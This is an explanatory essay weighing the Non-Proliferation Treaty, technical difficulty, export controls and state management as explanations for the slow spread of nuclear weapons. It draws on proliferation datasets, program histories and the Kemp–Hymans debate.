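# Did the Non-Proliferation Treaty or Technical Difficulty Limit the Spread of Nuclear Weapons?

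## The slow spread of nuclear weapons and the rival explanations

Nuclear proliferation is the spread of nuclear weapons to states that did not have them. Nine states have nuclear weapons today: the United States, Russia, the United Kingdom, France, China, Israel, India, Pakistan and North Korea. The main international agreement against further spread is the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968 and came into force in 1970. Nearly every state has joined it. Researchers disagree about how much the treaty limited the number of nuclear states, and how much other factors did, such as the technical difficulty of building a bomb, pressure from the great powers, and the fact that some governments never wanted one.

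In March 1963, when four countries had nuclear weapons, President John F. Kennedy said at a news conference that he could see a world in the 1970s in which 15, 20 or 25 nations had them. Only five of today's nine nuclear-armed states have acquired them since, according to *Has the Nuclear Nonproliferation Treaty Limited The Spread of Nuclear Weapons?*, an essay from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) in Washington, although dozens of states have the money, scientists and technology to do so.

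### Who got the bomb, and when

Governments hide weapons programs, so dating them takes some judgment. Much of the statistical research relies on one of two lists. Singh and Way compiled one in *The Correlates of Nuclear Proliferation* (2004), and Way later updated it. *Codebook and Data Notes for "Determinants of Nuclear Weapons Proliferation"* (Jo and Gartzke 2006) explains the other, state by state. *Making it Personal* (Way and Weeks 2012) prints the two side by side. The table takes the start of each program from Jo and Gartzke and the year of the first weapon from Way and Weeks.

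| State | Program began | First weapon | Basis for the date |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 1945 | Test, then use in war |
| Soviet Union (now Russia) | 1943 | 1949 | Test |
| United Kingdom | 1941 | 1952 | Test |
| France | 1954 | 1960 | Test |
| China | 1956 | 1964 | Test |
| Israel | 1955 | 1966 or 1969 | No acknowledged test; components ready to assemble in 1966 |
| South Africa | 1971 | 1979 | First completed weapon; dismantling ordered in 1990 |
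| Pakistan | 1972 | 1987 | Strong hint from a leading weapons scientist; tests in 1998 |
| India | 1964 | 1988 | Components ready for quick assembly; first test explosion in 1974 |
| North Korea | 1982 | 2006 | Test |

India's acquisition of nuclear weapons is hard to date because it set off what it called a peaceful nuclear explosion in 1974 but, according to Jo and Gartzke, held off making weapons until 1988. A researcher who treats the first test as the threshold would date India's acquisition fourteen years earlier.

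Kutchesfahani (2018) points out in *The NPT at 50* that South Africa is the only state to have given up nuclear weapons it built itself. President F. W. de Klerk decided to stop production in November 1989 and ordered officials to dismantle the existing devices in February 1990. South Africa had none left when it signed the NPT in July 1991. Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine also gave up nuclear weapons, but they had inherited theirs from the Soviet arsenal when the Soviet Union broke up. Neither of the two lists includes these three states, because none of them had set out to build a bomb.

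### Exploration, pursuit, acquisition

Researchers divide a state's path to the bomb into three stages. Exploration begins when political leaders authorise a look at the option, or when a state ties its nuclear research to the defence agencies that would run any weapons work. Pursuit is an explicit effort to get the bomb. Jo and Gartzke date it, where they can, from the year the highest decision maker authorised a program. Acquisition means having a weapon or, for states that never tested openly, components ready to assemble.

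Bleek (2017), in *When Did (and Didn't) States Proliferate?*, reviewed each case and counted 31 states that at least explored nuclear weapons, 17 that launched a weapons program and ten that acquired deliverable weapons. A second announcement of the paper gives 16 programs instead of 17. The updated Singh and Way list, which starts in 1945, has 25 states, 19 of which pursued weapons. Jo and Gartzke list 21 programs, including those of wartime Germany and Japan. All of the lists have ten acquisitions if North Korea's 2006 test is added to Jo and Gartzke's.

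By Bleek's larger figure, 14 states considered building nuclear weapons but stopped before launching a program, while seven launched one but have no nuclear weapons today. Twice as many states therefore stopped before the serious technical work as during or after it, and well over a hundred never explored the option. Any explanation of the slow spread has to account for the states that stopped early. Technical difficulty may explain some of these cases, since a government may choose not to start a program it expects to fail.

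The lists differ most on borderline cases. Singh and Way's updated dates have Egypt pursuing a bomb from 1965 to 1974 and Libya from 1970 to 2003, while Jo and Gartzke give neither state a program. Jo and Gartzke credit Sweden and Yugoslavia with full programs, but Singh and Way class both as only exploring the option. Iraq's program runs from 1982 to 1995 on one list and from 1973 to 2002 on the other. Way and Weeks took no side because they thought reasonable analysts could set the threshold at different levels, and they ran their own models on both sets of dates.

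These choices affect how the treaty's record is judged. CSIS names Libya among the members that tried to cheat, but a study using Jo and Gartzke's dates would contain no Libyan program and so no Libyan cheating. Sweden shut down its work in 1969 and ratified the NPT in January 1970, so one list has a weapons program ending just before Sweden joined, while the other treats Sweden as never having seriously tried to build weapons.

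### Why fissile material is the main hurdle

Every nuclear weapon needs fissile material, either highly enriched uranium or plutonium, to sustain the explosive chain reaction. Neither occurs naturally in usable form. Only about 0.7 percent of natural uranium is uranium-235, the variety a bomb needs. Nearly all the rest is uranium-238, which reacts the same way chemically and weighs about one percent more. An enrichment plant has to use that small weight difference to separate the two, typically by spinning uranium gas through long chains of centrifuges, until the share of uranium-235 reaches roughly 90 percent. A reactor creates plutonium inside uranium fuel, and a reprocessing plant then dissolves the dangerously radioactive spent fuel and extracts the plutonium chemically.

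A bomb needs only a small amount of nuclear material. CSIS gives the international inspectors' benchmark for one weapon as 25 kilograms of weapons-grade uranium. But the plants that make the material are large, expensive and hard to run, whereas most of the scientific secrets of the early bomb projects, as *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation* (Hymans 2013) notes, came out long ago. Egypt's nuclear ambitions stalled because it never obtained the large reactors it needed to make plutonium, which is why Jo and Gartzke do not count it as having had a nuclear weapons program.

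In 2004 Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the International Atomic Energy Agency, said that by some estimates 40 countries or more had the know-how to produce nuclear weapons. He immediately added the condition that they have the required fissile material. Sagan (2010) quotes this condition in a chapter on nuclear latency, the ability to build a bomb fairly quickly without having done so. The figure is often repeated, and without the condition it makes far more states look close to a bomb than are.

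### What the treaty requires

Under the NPT, the nuclear-weapon states are the five that exploded a nuclear device before 1 January 1967: the United States, the Soviet Union (now Russia), the United Kingdom, France and China. Every other state joins as a non-nuclear-weapon state. Six of the treaty's eleven articles matter most to the debate over its effect.

- Article I forbids the nuclear-weapon states to transfer nuclear weapons to anyone, or to help a non-nuclear-weapon state make them.
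- Article II binds the non-nuclear-weapon states not to receive, make or otherwise acquire nuclear weapons, and not to seek help in making them.
- Article III requires the non-nuclear-weapon states to accept international inspection of their civilian nuclear material. It also bars all members from exporting fissile material, or equipment for producing it, to such states unless inspection applies.
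- Article IV affirms an "inalienable right" to peaceful nuclear energy and promises cooperation in using it.
- Article VI commits every member to pursue negotiations in good faith towards nuclear disarmament. It sets no deadline.
- Article X allows a member to leave on three months' notice, with a statement of its reasons to the UN Security Council.

The bargain favored the nuclear-weapon states, and the other states objected at the time. Argentina's ambassador to the United Nations called it "the disarmament of the disarmed". The non-nuclear-weapon states also asked for guarantees against nuclear attack, but Kutchesfahani notes that no article of the treaty provides them. States that wanted this protection therefore had to get it from an alliance.

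Of the nuclear-armed states, India, Israel and Pakistan never signed the treaty. North Korea joined, but announced its withdrawal in 2003 with one day's notice and tested a weapon three years later. The treaty also had fewer members at first. France and China did not join until 1992, and Bunk's *The Puzzle of Non-Proliferation* lists Argentina, Brazil and South Africa among the early non-members with active weapons programs. The treaty was initially set to last only 25 years, but its members extended it indefinitely in 1995.

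Iran could become the second state to leave the treaty. John (2026), in *Iran considers exiting Non-Proliferation Treaty*, reported in September that a withdrawal bill was before the Iranian parliament. In November the Iranian state broadcaster Press TV, in *NPT withdrawal a 'serious national demand' in Iran* (2026), quoted a member of parliament who questioned the treaty's relevance after attacks on the country's nuclear sites. On 23 November the chair of parliament's national security committee said that deputies were ready to pass a withdrawal law urgently, according to NEWSru.co.il's *Парламент Ирана готов в экстренном порядке принять закон о выходе из договора* (2026). Iran was still a party to the treaty on that date.

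The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) carries out the inspections. Lumen Learning's *Nuclear Proliferation* recounts that the agency dates from 1957, before the treaty, and grew out of President Eisenhower's 1953 Atoms for Peace proposal. For the NPT, a state declares its nuclear material and facilities, and inspectors check the declarations against what they find, looking for any diversion to weapons. This accounting and inspection is called safeguards. The IAEA reports its findings but cannot punish anyone, so other governments decide whether to impose sanctions or take harsher action. Researchers use the term nonproliferation regime for the whole arrangement of treaty, inspections, export controls and enforcement.

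### Five explanations and what they predict

The explanations are compatible, and most scholars accept some mixture of them. But they have different implications for when and where programs should stop, so they can be tested against the evidence.

Technical difficulty is the simplest explanation. On this view, few states have the bomb because few can produce fissile material and turn it into a working weapon, and the rest lack the skill, money or time. If so, programs should stall at the enrichment or reprocessing plant, mostly in states with weak industry, and later programs should do better than early ones as knowledge and equipment spread. Hymans found that later programs did worse. Of 17 dedicated projects, the seven that began before 1970 all succeeded, in about seven years on average. Only three of the ten later ones had succeeded by 2013, and those took about seventeen years. This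 counts heavily against a purely technological version of the argument. A version based on organisational capacity remains possible, since most of the later attempts came from developing countries, and a less capable organisation can fail at an easier task.

The technology-denial explanation is that states that could not make the equipment themselves tried to buy it, and exporters refused or came under pressure to refuse. *Proliferation and the Logic of the Nuclear Market* (Gheorghe 2019) describes a contest among suppliers, buyers and "thwarters", in which the United States and the Soviet Union blocked purchases. If this explanation is right, programs that depend on imports should fail once exporters coordinate, as they began to do in the mid-1970s. Home-grown programs should continue, and a state that can still buy the technology despite the embargo should acquire nuclear weapons.

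According to the treaty explanation, membership itself changes behaviour. Inspections make cheating more likely to be exposed and reassure members that their neighbours are not pursuing weapons. If so, programs should stop around the time a state joins, members should start fewer programs than comparable non-members, and the effect should grow as inspections improve. Kaplow (2022), in *Signing Away the Bomb*, treats near-universal membership and high compliance as a success that needs explaining, and CSIS adds that no state has managed to produce a nuclear weapon while under the treaty and its safeguards. But Hymans objects that inspections and export bans were weak until the early 1990s (inspectors missed Iraq's large secret program), when projects had already been slowing down for two decades.

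Another explanation credits alliances and coercion by the states behind the treaty, rather than the treaty itself. A government with a nuclear-armed protector has less need of its own bomb, and the protector can threaten to withdraw its help if the government builds one. The same powers can use sanctions or force against other states. If this explanation is right, the states that abandon weapons programs should mostly be those that depend on a superpower, and they should stop when the superpower discovers the program and applies pressure, regardless of what they have signed. States with no patron, or whose patron ignores the program, should continue. The Belfer Center policy brief *Nuclear Energy and the Spread of Nuclear Weapons* also discusses intelligence and sanctions in examining why states with civilian nuclear power have not been significantly more likely to seek or acquire weapons.

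The low-demand explanation is that most governments did not want the bomb enough to try to build it. In *The Psychology of Nuclear Proliferation* (2006), Hymans traces the choice to leaders' ideas of national identity and gives little weight to outside constraints. If so, most capable states should never start a program, abstention should be common among states outside the treaty as well as members, and programs should end when leaders or regimes change. Some programs did end this way. Romania's stopped after the fall of Nicolae Ceaușescu in 1989, and Brazil's stopped under a new president in 1990, some years before Brazil joined the NPT.

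### "Limited" compared with what?

Saying that the treaty limited the spread of nuclear weapons means comparing today's nine nuclear states with the number there would have been without it, which nobody can observe. People often use Kennedy's warning as an estimate of that number, but forecasts can be wrong. Pelopidas (2011), in *Oracles of Proliferation*, argues that officials and scholars, optimists and pessimists alike, have taken for granted that the number of nuclear states tends to rise over time. Without that assumption, a total of nine is less surprising, and there is less reason to credit the treaty for it.

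On the other hand, a count of programs that visibly stopped may miss much of what the treaty achieved, because no dataset records a government's decision not to start a program for fear that inspectors would catch it. CSIS makes this point in the treaty's defence.

A treaty can have high compliance because it constrains its members, changing what they do, or because it screens them, attracting only states that would have complied anyway. High compliance alone therefore does not show that the NPT limited the spread of nuclear weapons. Budjeryn (2016), in *The Power of the NPT*, asks whether the treaty contributed to the disarmament of Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine or merely recorded decisions they had taken for other reasons. Statistical studies try to separate the two explanations by comparing members with similar non-members.

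The answer also depends on how one imagines a world without the NPT. Hymans warns that counterfactuals lose plausibility unless they change as little of history as possible. In his example, supposing that Iraq's secret nuclear project ran undisturbed through the 1990s also requires supposing that Saddam Hussein never invaded Kuwait, though he had strong reasons of his own to do so. For the NPT, the smallest change is to remove the treaty and keep everything that did not depend on it. The IAEA would still exist, and Washington would still have had reasons to keep its allies from building bombs.

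South Korea shows how hard it can be to separate the explanations in a single case. It signed an agreement with France in 1972 to build a reprocessing plant, then received American guarantees of protection and ratified the NPT in April 1975. Jo and Gartzke date the end of its weapons program to that year, which fits the treaty and alliance explanations equally well. According to the updated Singh and Way dates, South Korea pursued the bomb until 1978, three years after it ratified the treaty.

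## The cost and difficulty of building a bomb

If most states are unable to build a nuclear weapon, the treaty and the alliances did much less to limit the spread of these weapons, because most governments would have failed or never tried regardless of what they had signed. Researchers know a good deal about what the first programs cost and how long they took, but much less about the later ones. Scott Kemp holds that the central technical barrier fell decades ago, which seems incompatible with Jacques Hymans's finding that bomb projects have become slower and more likely to fail.

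### What programs have cost

The Manhattan Project, the American program of the Second World War, cost about $2 billion through 1945. The Nuclear Threat Initiative (NTI) puts the total at about $21.6 billion in later prices. Producing fissile material took 84 percent of the money, with 63 percent spent on highly enriched uranium at Oak Ridge in Tennessee and 21 percent on plutonium at Hanford in Washington State. The remaining 16 percent paid for everything else, including the laboratory at Los Alamos that designed the bombs.

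These shares slightly overstate the spending on fissile material, because the Oak Ridge money also paid for a headquarters, utilities and a research laboratory. But Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* lists $512 million for one enrichment plant there and $478 million for another, which together made up about half of the project's budget.

A later program would need to spend far less. The United States had built three kinds of enrichment plant as well as its plutonium reactors, in a hurry, before anyone knew that a bomb would work. In the mid-1960s, a study at the Livermore weapons laboratory in California estimated that a reactor and processing plants to support a handful of weapons a year would cost a small country $60 million to build and about $10 million a year to run, with several hundred staff (National Security Archive, 2025). Plutonium production was still the main expense.

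Enrichment may since have become even cheaper. *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (Kemp 2014), quoted in *Progress in uranium enrichment for weapons* (Milan 2025), compares a wartime plant at Oak Ridge, which employed some 12,000 people at its peak, with gas centrifuge plants. By the 1960s, Kemp writes, a handful of engineers and a few dozen technicians could build a centrifuge plant that enriched enough uranium for one bomb a year, and by 2014 such a plant might have cost as little as $20 million. George Tenet, a former director of the CIA, put the price of becoming a nuclear power at $100 million.

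Iraq's experience is hard to reconcile with such low estimates. *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation* reports that Iraq spent roughly a billion dollars over nearly a decade, ten times Tenet's estimate and fifty times Kemp's, and produced only tiny quantities of enriched uranium, none of it highly enriched. The low estimates are for a working plant and presumably exclude the failed attempts and years of training that come first in a struggling program. A country's wealth does not predict success either. By the same essay's figures, the states that built the bomb had a lower average income per head when they started than the states that tried and failed.

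### The Nth Country Experiment

Designing the bomb took only a small part of the Manhattan Project's budget, and by the 1960s American officials wanted to know how hard the design work would be for a newcomer. Analysts called the question of who would get the bomb next the "Nth country problem". In spring 1964 the Livermore laboratory hired two new physics PhDs, David Dobson and David Pipkorn, and asked them to design a militarily significant weapon without classified information. Robert Selden joined them in March 1965, and Pipkorn left the following year.

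The laboratory had expected the work to take one year, but it took until the spring of 1967, though it used only three person-years of labor, according to the summary report. To avoid giving hints through facial expressions, the supervising committee communicated with the physicists only in writing. Dobson and Selden judged their final design credible without a test. According to the National Security Archive, James Frank, a veteran weapons designer who edited the report, later told them that it would have produced an explosion on the scale of Hiroshima. The experiment's conclusion was that a government with limited resources could develop a credible weapon.

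That conclusion goes further than the evidence. The physicists built nothing and never had to obtain plutonium. They could use Livermore's computers and its unclassified technical support, and they knew from the start that a bomb was possible, which the Los Alamos scientists had not known. They also recorded some possible security leaks, at the laboratory and in published work. When an official asked whether any three physicists could have done it, Frank suggested that they could not, because the laboratory was highly selective and these three were in the top quarter of American physics PhDs.

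The physicists had chosen the harder of the two known types of bomb, partly because it was the more interesting problem. Two Livermore reviewers pointed out that a real government might care more about quick results. In this respect, the experiment may have overstated the difficulty. It is good evidence that by 1967 a few very able people could produce a design from open sources, but it provides almost no evidence on whether a state could keep several hundred people working on the rest of the project for years.

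### Skill that is not written down

Frank himself doubted that documents would take a program very far. In briefings on the experiment, he recalled the postwar belief that a few pieces of paper could give another country the secret of the bomb, and said most technical people thought understanding was much harder to transfer. MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995), two sociologists at the University of Edinburgh, later made this a general argument in *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, arguing that weapons work depends heavily on tacit knowledge. Physics Today's *Learning to build the bomb* quotes their definition of it as knowledge that nobody has put into explicit form, and perhaps nobody can, so documents cannot effectively store it or pass it on. People acquire it by doing the work or by working beside someone who has. The sociologists argue that if all the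 designers retired without training successors, a state that wanted the bomb again would partly have to reinvent it.

Mackenzie and Spinardi draw much of their evidence from attempts to copy the bomb. *Isn't it time we forgot about the atomic bomb?*, a newspaper version of their argument, recounts that Klaus Fuchs, a Los Alamos physicist, gave the Soviet Union a detailed description of the American plutonium bomb in June 1945. Soviet physicists were among the best in Europe, and Stalin gave them top priority, but they still needed four years to copy it, slightly longer than the Americans had taken to invent it. Britain also took longer than the original project, although several British scientists had worked on the bomb at Los Alamos. The Americans had also underestimated the difficulty. The physicist Eugene Wigner advised his colleague Edward Teller not to join Los Alamos because the job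 would be too easy, but the laboratory ended up needing several thousand staff.

*Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, an article by Dennis in the CIA's journal, gives an American example. When Livermore opened in 1952, its designers had access to everything Los Alamos had written down, but their first two test devices failed, and one did not knock over the tower it stood on. Dennis also reports that an American laboratory needs about ten years to turn an excellent astrophysicist into a capable weapons designer, and that the country had only about 50 such designers at the height of the Cold War.

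Several facts weaken this evidence. The Soviet Union spent much of those four years building a plutonium industry in a country devastated by war, as MacKenzie and Spinardi acknowledge, so a lack of skill was not the only cause of the delay. Livermore's designers failed partly because they were trying to make weapons completely different from those of Los Alamos, with new materials. A state that wants one simple bomb does not need to do this, and it does not need the kind of designers who refined the American arsenal. MacKenzie and Spinardi also concede that people willing to take short cuts might put together a crude device reasonably quickly, and say that South Africa did so to some extent.

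Skill can also become less tacit with time. Dennis gives the example of the standard method for copying DNA, which at first worked only in laboratories that had a technician with "golden hands". Laboratories now buy a machine that does it. If the same thing has happened in precision manufacturing and electronics, a program starting today needs fewer people with rare skills than one starting in 1950.

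Experience of building nuclear weapons was scarcest in the 1940s, when the programs were fastest, so a shortage of that experience cannot explain why later programs did worse. A shortage of more general practical skills might explain it. Dennis notes that bomb builders need practical ability in many older fields, such as metallurgy and electronics, and that American physicists of the 1930s had often learned electronics as boys by building their own radios. Many of the later programs began in countries where such skills were much scarcer.

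Dennis concludes that missing tacit knowledge rarely stops a nuclear program, but makes early failures more common and the program slower and more expensive. According to press reports he cites, China gave Pakistan bomb blueprints and enough highly enriched uranium for two weapons in 1982. He judges that this did little to speed up the program, because the Pakistanis still had to learn how to build a bomb. By Way and Weeks's dating, Pakistan had a weapon about five years later. This is weak support for his view, because we don't know how long Pakistan would have taken alone, but it does suggest that even generous help does not produce a bomb immediately.

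### Kemp on the centrifuge

Producing fissile material is the most expensive part of building a bomb, so the technical explanation depends mainly on how hard that is. Kemp, a nuclear engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) who had advised the State Department, examined the history of centrifuge development in twenty countries, along with formerly secret American and British government studies. He concludes that nearly all states could build the basic centrifuge of the 1960s without foreign help or any materials that exporters could control. In an interview for MIT News' *3 Questions*, he said that technology was once a barrier but slowly stopped being one in the 1970s and 1980s. He reasons that the machine has not changed, while ordinary manufacturing has improved almost everywhere.

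Accounts of his article differ on how many countries managed with limited means. According to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), 14 countries acquired centrifuges with minimal technical and human resources. Jenkins, a former British ambassador to the IAEA, gives 13 of the twenty in *Rethinking the Prevention of Nuclear Proliferation*, but he is counting states that built enrichment facilities without outside help. Both figures may be right, since a country can have foreign help and still use few people. Either way, the share is about two-thirds.

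Generalizing from these countries to nearly all states is a large step. If the twenty are states that built enrichment facilities, as Jenkins describes them, the sample mostly leaves out countries that tried and failed, and countries that never tried because they expected to fail. MIT News names Italy and Sweden among the independent developers, but neither is typical of the states that governments worry about. According to *Gas Centrifuges and Nuclear Proliferation*, Pakistan, Iraq, Iran and North Korea could not make centrifuges on their own and concentrated on illicit or questionable purchases abroad.

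Those purchases show that several of the most determined governments did not find developing centrifuges at home attractive, which is surprising if it is as easy as Kemp says. They do not refute him, because a government may buy to save time, and he accepts that export controls slow the work by forcing states to develop the machines and solve the problems themselves. He also thinks controls still help to keep higher-performance centrifuges from spreading.

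Even with these doubts, his evidence undermines the idea that difficulty alone kept the number of nuclear states low. More than a dozen countries developed centrifuges independently, and most of them never built a weapon. Italy and Sweden, for example, were able to enrich uranium, so something else stopped them.

### Hymans on the slowdown

The record of whole bomb projects, which Hymans starts from in *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions*, suggests the opposite. The table gives his dates and durations for the 17 projects. Each duration runs until the first successful test, until the state had usable weapons if there was no test, or until the state gave up if the project failed.

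| State | Project began | Years | Result by 2012 |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 1942 | 3 | Bomb |
| Soviet Union | 1945 | 4 | Bomb |
| United Kingdom | 1946 | 6 | Bomb |
| France | 1954 | 6 | Bomb |
| China | 1955 | 9 | Bomb |
| Israel | 1958 | 15 | Bomb |
| India | 1964 | 10 | Test of a "peaceful" device |
| Libya | 1970 | 33 | Abandoned |
| South Korea | 1970 | 8 | Abandoned |
| Pakistan | 1972 | 18 | Bomb |
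| South Africa | 1974 | 5 | Bomb |
| Yugoslavia | 1974 | 13 | Abandoned |
| Brazil | 1978 | 12 | Abandoned |
| North Korea | 1980 | 29 | Bomb |
| Iraq | 1982 | 9 | Abandoned |
| Iran | 1985 | 26 | Unresolved |
| Syria | 2001 | 6 | Abandoned |

Hymans's average of about 17 years for the later successes is based on three projects of very different lengths. South Africa took five years, less than most of the early projects, while North Korea took 29. Hymans counts North Korea's 2006 test as a failure and dates the country's success to 2009.

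The slowdown is smaller with Jo and Gartzke's starting years and Way and Weeks's dates for the first weapon. On those dates, the early successes took about ten years on average instead of seven, and the later ones about 16. Most of the change comes from the later date for India. The perfect early record is also partly due to Hymans leaving out Sweden and wartime Germany and Japan, which are all on Jo and Gartzke's list. Including them lowers the early success rate from seven in seven to seven in ten at best. That is still clearly better than the later rate of three in ten, so Hymans is right that the trend survives a change of list, though it is weaker than in his figures.

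A more serious problem is that some of the projects counted as "abandoned" might have succeeded if they had not been interrupted. Iraq's project ended with its defeat in the 1991 Gulf War, and Israeli aircraft destroyed Syria's suspected reactor in 2007. South Korea's project ended after it had obtained American protection, and Brazil's ended under a new president. None of these four had run for more than 12 years, and three had run for less than ten, while Israel needed 15 years to succeed and India needed ten. Libya and Yugoslavia are clearer cases of failure, because their projects had enough time and produced nothing.

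Hymans finds the obvious technical explanations unconvincing. Most of the later states had run a research reactor for years before they tried to build a bomb, whereas the first three programs had no such experience. Neither route to fissile material looks much easier than the other, since apart from the United States, six states succeeded first with plutonium and three with uranium. He also doubts that the later leaders simply wanted the bomb less. French prime ministers wavered throughout the 1950s, yet France tested a bomb within six years of deciding to build one.

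Hymans's own explanation is how the projects were managed. A bomb project needs large numbers of scientists and engineers to do careful work for years, and they do it best when they control their own work and can tell their superiors unwelcome facts. Strong professional bureaucracies resist a leader who wants to overrule the engineers. A leader in a state under personal rule, which Hymans calls "neopatrimonial", meets no such resistance. He replaces experts with loyalists, sets impossible deadlines or splits the project among rivals, and he is likely to interfere more if he badly wants the bomb. Most early projects were in states with strong professional bureaucracies, and most later ones were in states under personal rule.

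China is hard for the theory to explain, because Mao's rule was as personal as any and the bomb came nine years after the project began. *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation* credits the project's head, General Nie Rongzhen, who put expertise above political reliability and finished three years ahead of schedule. It argues that if he had only kept to the schedule, his scientists would have been caught up in the Cultural Revolution before they finished. This is plausible, and it did happen to China's nuclear submarine project. But the theory is hard to test with 17 cases if a contrary result can be attributed to one gifted general.

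Reviewers had similar reservations. According to a review from the Carnegie Endowment (2013), the book does illustrate the importance of good management, but its larger theory is far more ambitious. One of the book's examples is Yugoslavia, where President Tito ordered his generals to match India's 1974 test and they failed to do so. In *Roundtable, Volume VI, No. 3* (McAllister, Chase and colleagues, 2013), a discussion of the book, Gaurav Kampani was not convinced by the evidence that meddling leaders caused the failures, and Matthew Fuhrmann wanted closer attention to rival explanations. Neither disputed that the book was an important contribution.

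### Iraq and Libya

Kemp and Hymans come closest to agreeing about Iraq and Libya. Both states had oil money and leaders who wanted the bomb, but neither got it.

After Israel bombed an unfinished Iraqi reactor in 1981, Saddam Hussein ordered a secret weapons project, and Iraq's scientists responded with enthusiasm. *The Threat of Nuclear Proliferation* describes how the leadership then wore down their morale through years of distrustful and domineering treatment, while the project came to depend on unreliable foreign suppliers. One of Iraq's enrichment methods was an old American one from Oak Ridge, where a year of operation had yielded enough uranium for a single bomb. After invading Kuwait in 1990, Iraq tried to make one weapon within months from uranium that France and Russia had supplied earlier, but this effort also stalled. When the American bombing began, the regime made its leading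 nuclear staff stay inside their facilities as human shields.

Scholars still disagree about how close Iraq came to building a bomb. Hymans thinks its program was failing anyway and that Saddam had more or less given up on it. Målfrid Braut-Hegghammer's *Unclear Physics* (2016) compares Iraq and Libya, using documents and interviews with people from both programs, and concludes that Iraq almost succeeded while Libya never came near. She attributes both outcomes largely to state capacity, meaning whether a government has institutions that can plan and carry out a complicated project. Like Hymans, she emphasizes weak institutions. But she doubts that dictators control their nuclear programs as firmly as outsiders assume, and she gives more weight than he does to scientists who acted on their own and leaders who did not know what was going on.

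Libya spent 33 years on its nuclear weapons project, by Hymans's dates, but its technical capacity was too weak for purchased equipment to make up the difference. The Pakistani engineer A. Q. Khan reportedly promised Libya a complete system for producing weapons, but Dennis finds it unclear who there could have used it. Muammar Qaddafi had already bought advanced conventional weapons that nobody in his armed forces could operate. Even if Khan had delivered everything, Libya would still have depended on him for the skills to build a bomb with it.

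### Can both findings be true?

Kemp's and Hymans's findings are largely compatible because they measured different things. Kemp asks what a competent organisation needs to build a centrifuge, while Hymans looks at how organisations performed over a whole weapons project. A task can become easier even as the people attempting it become, on average, less able to do it. Kemp told MIT News that the remaining hard part is knowing how to run a research and development program, and that Libya's own institutions, and possibly Iraq's, seem to have held them back.

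Kemp and Hymans still disagree about how common the problem is, with Kemp limiting it to a small subset of future proliferators and Hymans treating it as normal in most developing countries. The record since 1970 fits Hymans's view better among the states that have tried to build a bomb. Iran also fits, since it still has no bomb more than 40 years after the starting date Hymans gives, though sabotage, attack and the government's own hesitation may account for much of that delay.

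Export controls and secrecy could also have caused part of the slowdown. Exporters began to coordinate at about the time projects started to do worse. The controls were weak at first, as Hymans objects, but having to evade even weak controls can slow a project. A government that has to buy through middlemen gets poorer equipment and less advice about using it, and one that has to hide its project cannot recruit openly or ask outsiders to check the work. Kemp makes the related point that technology barriers can aggravate a state's internal weaknesses. If so, Iraq's bad management and bad suppliers were not separate causes, and it may be impossible to say clearly which held it back.

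South Africa is the main evidence against the view that controls and secrecy were the main reason later programs took longer. Its program was small and covert, yet by Hymans's dates it was the fastest of the later programs. Pakistan took more than three times as long, even though it reportedly received blueprints and bomb material from abroad. But two cases cannot settle the question, and ten projects are too few to separate the effect of controls from that of management.

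Which states tried to build a bomb also matters. By the 1970s, many of the countries with strong industry and professional bureaucracies either had the bomb already or had decided against it, so the later projects came mostly from states that were less able to carry them out. In the roundtable by McAllister and colleagues, Michael Chase observes that the states most likely to succeed quickly today are American allies such as South Korea and Japan. Thomas Reed and Danny Stillman, two veterans of the American nuclear program whom Hymans quotes, believe that a well-industrialised society could have a bomb in under three years. Hymans thinks such estimates badly underestimate the difficulty. Since 1978 the only new projects on his list have been those of North Korea, Iraq, Iran and Syria, so no country of the kind Reed and Stillman had in mind has tested their estimate.

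## Export controls and foreign help

A government that cannot build an enrichment or reprocessing plant may be able to buy one or get one from a friendly state. Export controls are meant to prevent such transfers. Whether they limited the spread of nuclear weapons depends on how much foreign help improves a state's chances of getting the bomb, and on how much of that help the controls stopped.

### How denial is supposed to work

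The governments that supply nuclear technology agree on a list of sensitive items, and firms need their own government's approval to export anything on it. The governments allow some sales, such as reactors, if the buyer accepts safeguards. They refuse to sell enrichment or reprocessing plants to countries that have neither, because a country with only a reactor cannot turn its fuel into bomb material.

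Safeguards may cover either the item sold or every nuclear facility the buyer has. Without the stricter version, called full-scope safeguards, a state could buy an inspected reactor, train its engineers on it and build a second one without inspections.

Export controls do not work if a buyer can go to another supplier. Gheorghe therefore describes the system as a cartel, whose members apply the same rules so that customers cannot use competition between sellers to get better terms.

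### From Atoms for Peace to the Nuclear Suppliers Group

At first the United States shared almost nothing, even with Britain and Canada, its partners in the wartime project. But by the early 1950s several other countries could build reactors and were willing to sell them. Eisenhower's Atoms for Peace program offered nuclear help to states that would forgo the bomb. The Soviet Union soon started a similar program, and each superpower hoped to control the trade by becoming a supplier.

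India used this competition skilfully. Homi Bhabha, who ran its nuclear program, accepted an invitation to Moscow in July 1955, just as the Americans were arranging to set up a reactor near Bombay. Indian officials later made sure that Washington knew what the Soviets were offering. According to Gheorghe, Britain supplied the design of India's first research reactor. Canada supplied a larger one, called CIRUS, with heavy water from the United States. An American firm helped design the reprocessing plant, apparently without needing an export license. India refused international safeguards on these facilities and made its own arrangements with each supplier. In May 1974 it set off a nuclear explosion with plutonium from the Canadian reactor.

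India had never signed the NPT, so it had not broken the treaty, but other governments were alarmed that a country could get so far through civilian trade. France was hoping at the time to sell enrichment or reprocessing technology to Iran, Pakistan and South Korea. A committee of suppliers had been working since 1970 on which exports were most dangerous. In 1975 the United States and the Soviet Union set up the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), which France and West Germany joined reluctantly, under pressure from both superpowers. The group's guidelines of January 1976 asked members not to sell enrichment or reprocessing plants to countries without them, and required strict inspection of any such plant they did sell.

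South Korea, which American analysts had thought could have a bomb within ten years, soon lost the reprocessing plant that France had offered it. The United States persuaded France to withdraw the offer in return for compensation, Canada threatened to withhold reactors, and the South Korean government began to back down in January 1976. This is probably the best example of denial working, but the NSG did not adopt its guidelines until that month, so direct American pressure mattered more than the group's rules.

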